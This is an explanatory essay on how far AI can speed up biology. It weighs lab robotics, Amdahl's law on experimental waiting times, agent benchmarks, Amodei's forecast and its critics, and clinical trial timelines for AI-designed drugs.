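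Robots aren't automatically more precise than people. In 2014, researchers gave a robot a pipetting protocol written for people, and the results varied up to three times as much as before, while the work took twice as long. Mahajan (2026), in *Heuristics for lab robotics, and where its future may go*, concludes from conversations with people in the field that machines could do most laboratory procedures, but that automating them often isn't worth the effort. Someone has to program a liquid handler for each task, which is worthwhile if the machine will repeat the task thousands of times, but not if a student will do it twice.

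A lack of knowledge can also be mistaken for a lack of manual skill. In a 2025 study, beginners doing laboratory work gained little from the help of chatbots. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the transcripts and found that the chatbots had often given bad advice. Newer models give much better advice. So the study is weaker evidence than it first seemed that manual skill is a barrier.

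### How much waiting limits a project

Even perfect robots would have to wait for cells to grow. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that if only part of a job can go faster, the rest soon determines how long the whole job takes. Suppose a share w of a project is waiting on living material, and AI makes everything else s times faster. Then:

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If waiting takes up 70% of a project, an AI that does the rest ten times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.37. An AI that does the rest instantly speeds it up only slightly more, by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

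The calculation treats the 70% as fixed, but AI could also reduce the waiting. Imagine a project that takes 100 weeks. Thinking and planning take 30 of them, six cell experiments take five weeks each, and a mouse study takes 40. The changes in this table add up from row to row:

| Change | Thinking | Cells | Mice or substitute | Total weeks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 | 1 |
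| Thinking becomes instant | 0 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 1.4 |
| The cell experiments run in two batches of three | 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 2 |
| Better choices make the second batch unnecessary | 0 | 5 | 40 | 45 | 2.2 |
| A five-week test on human tissue replaces the mice | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the largest gain comes from removing the longest wait. Experiments can run side by side only if none of them depends on another's result. A tissue test can replace the mice only if it predicts what researchers wanted to learn from them, and researchers would first have to establish that it does, probably through experiments on mice.

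Running experiments side by side already works well. In 2022 Genki Kanda, now deputy director of the Tokyo center, and his colleagues had a Maholo robot turn stem cells into retinal cells, with software choosing the conditions. They tested 143 sets of conditions in 111 days. The best culture scored 88% higher than their starting method on a measure of how many cells had developed the right pigment. The robot didn't speed up the cells' development, and each culture takes over a month, so testing them one at a time would have taken more than a decade.

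Choosing better experiments is harder for current models. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. The agents usually interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Reilly and colleagues based the criteria on what the laboratory actually did, so an agent could lose marks for a different experiment that was just as good. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it, which seems easier to fix than a lack of knowledge.

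### Forecasts of faster biology

The best-known optimistic forecast is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He has in mind millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can direct laboratory work.

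He lists the speed of cells and animals among the main limits on what intelligence can do, and doubts that anyone could get a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others. His argument for a tenfold speed-up concerns a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, such as gene editing with CRISPR, which he thinks drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years or so to realise it could edit genes.

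Amodei's forecast is compatible with Amdahl's law because it is about how many discoveries biologists make each year, while the law limits how soon any one project finishes. If biologists run ten times as many good projects at once, they can make ten times as many discoveries without finishing any project sooner. This requires enough independent projects, and enough robots, cells and money to run them. Amodei guesses that most of the major discoveries are independent.

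The CRISPR example is less convincing than it looks, because part of the delay was a wait for data. In 2005 several groups noticed that bits of CRISPR DNA matched the DNA of viruses that other people had by then sequenced. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would have had much less DNA to compare. McCarty sees a similar limit today. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli*, and he thinks AI will need faster experiments and better measurements before it can help as much as Amodei hopes. His remedies include faster-growing bacteria and cheaper DNA. The price of DNA stopped falling in about 2020.

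A more recent forecast assumes less powerful AI. In *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, TsviBT (2026) supposes that AI progress levels off, leaving faster, more reliable versions of today's systems. Some tasks might then go 10 or 100 times faster, but TsviBT expects much smaller gains in designing new kinds of experiment and in conceptual understanding. The LabBench results fit this forecast, but they cover only models from a single month, and models have often improved quickly at things they were recently bad at.

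Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than its abilities do. They cite Amodei's compressed century as an example of the view that superintelligence will easily overcome such obstacles. This is a little unfair, since Amodei discusses regulation and clinical trials at some length. He expects AI to find ways round these obstacles over time, while Kapoor and his colleagues doubt that this will happen quickly without deliberate reform. According to Neely's (2026) summary of their view in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, AI may speed up drug discovery while trials still take years, so people should ask whether they can redesign the trials.

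### Trials of drugs designed with AI

Amodei has since suggested in an interview that trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its length. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI may well improve on that. But researchers still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results.

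Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and drugs' effects in these rats predict their effects in people unusually well. Almost 84% of large final-stage trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. This should attract companies, yet she counts only two drugs in late development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because few of them will break a bone in any given year. This costs $500 million to $1 billion.

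Teslo is right that confidence in a drug doesn't shorten its trial, but a larger effect can. As a rule of thumb, if a drug's effect is twice as large, proving it takes about a quarter as many patients. Amodei similarly notes that regulators cleared the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months. Better drugs could therefore mean smaller and sometimes shorter trials, though a one-year trial can't show whether a drug is safe to take for five years.

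Rules also cause some of the waiting. A trial that measured bone density instead of fractures could finish much sooner. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept this measure, and blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and a slow official process more than on the science. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them, without a separate review by the regulator. People in the industry told Teslo that patients there get their first doses about twice as fast as in the United States. This supports Kapoor and colleagues, since organisations can change rules and funding.

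The results from drugs designed with AI are mixed. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted those that had completed trials by the end of 2023. Of the 24 that finished the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. Of the ten that finished the second phase, which tests whether a drug seems to work, four succeeded, about the usual rate. Ten drugs are too few to show whether AI helps at that stage, but the pattern is what we would expect if AI had become good at designing safe molecules but was no better than people at predicting which ones will cure a disease.

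Later trials have had mixed results. In 2025 the company Recursion dropped a drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain because longer follow-up hadn't confirmed early signs that it worked. A shorter trial might have wrongly suggested that it did. That December, Takeda reported success in final-stage trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill whose designers relied heavily on physical simulation as well as machine learning. The main measurements came after 16 weeks of treatment, but the trials took about two years.

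The TNIK drug for lung scarring shows the same difference in speed. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, says it went from choosing the target to having a candidate molecule in about 18 months, a step that usually takes several years. Patients in the later trial took the drug for only 12 weeks, but the first results came well over a year after the first dose. AI seems to have shortened the design work far more than the testing.

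A higher success rate would help patients even if trials became no shorter. If 20% of drugs succeeded instead of 10%, companies would get twice as many working drugs from the same number of trials and waste fewer patients' time on drugs that don't work. Raising the success rate probably depends on better data from people, because most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from cells in dishes and from animals. Teslo points out that the human data come largely from early trials, so the models can improve only as fast as those trials produce results.
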